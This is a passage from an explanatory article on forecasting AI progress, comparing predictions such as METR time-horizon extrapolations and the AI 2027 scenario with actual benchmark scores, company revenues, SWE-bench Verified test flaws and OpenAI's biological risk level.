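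In November METR released a new version of its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this as evidence that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

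### AI 2027 and forecasts that ran ahead

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI systems taking over AI research in 2027 and accelerating progress. Its path required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best model had reached about 75%, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. Another commenter read the scenario's fastest curve as giving an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview had still not reached four hours in May 2026.

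In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario. It estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events the scenario places two years after publication would happen about three years after it.

People now disagree about whether AI is still progressing more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. METR found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which Zvi considers several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that both the scenario and extrapolations of METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He points out that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew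 much more slowly than either predicts.

Both claims can be true, because benchmark scores can improve quickly while performance on everyday research tasks improves slowly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours, from 23% in March to 46%. But a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours on METR's tasks would suggest a success rate well above half on tasks that short. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so its figures don't show a clean trend either.

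### Errors about money, effort and tests

Some of the largest forecasting errors had little to do with the three Stanford reasons. The forecasters Epoch AI studied expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They misjudged customers and sales, but this error could still affect later forecasts of ability, since a company with nearly twice the expected income can pay for more training.

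Some forecasters expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores to avoid scrutiny. They misjudged the companies' behaviour, and this may have lowered the forecast even among people who judged the models' abilities correctly.

Flawed tests may partly explain why forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and a model that solved all the others would score just under 84%, below the forecast of 88%. A model could still score higher, because models had seen some of the problems in training and could have learned the expected answers. Before seeing these results, Epoch AI thought flaws were unlikely to explain the shortfall, because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

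The Stanford reasons explain other errors better. FrontierMath Tier 4 fits the argument about emergence, since scores near zero gave little indication of how steeply they would rise. The 2022 result on MATH partly fits the argument about prompts, because models that wrote out their reasoning did much better than the earlier scores suggested. But that result also reflected Google's effort in training its model further on mathematical text. Nobody has measured how much of the forecasting error each factor caused.

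Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right, but they overlooked how much models could help people with only basic training. They probably missed this because general models have so many possible uses. OpenAI also sets the level itself, so the forecast depended on the company's caution as well as on its models.

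Such mistakes are much easier to diagnose when forecasters write down their reasons. For his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt had listed several changes that might raise the MATH score, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. Most of them happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data as well. He had also assumed that the next record would build on Minerva's mathematical training. The new record-holder, a version of GPT-4, was trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The first error lowered his forecast and the second raised it, so the forecast was more accurate than the reasoning behind it.
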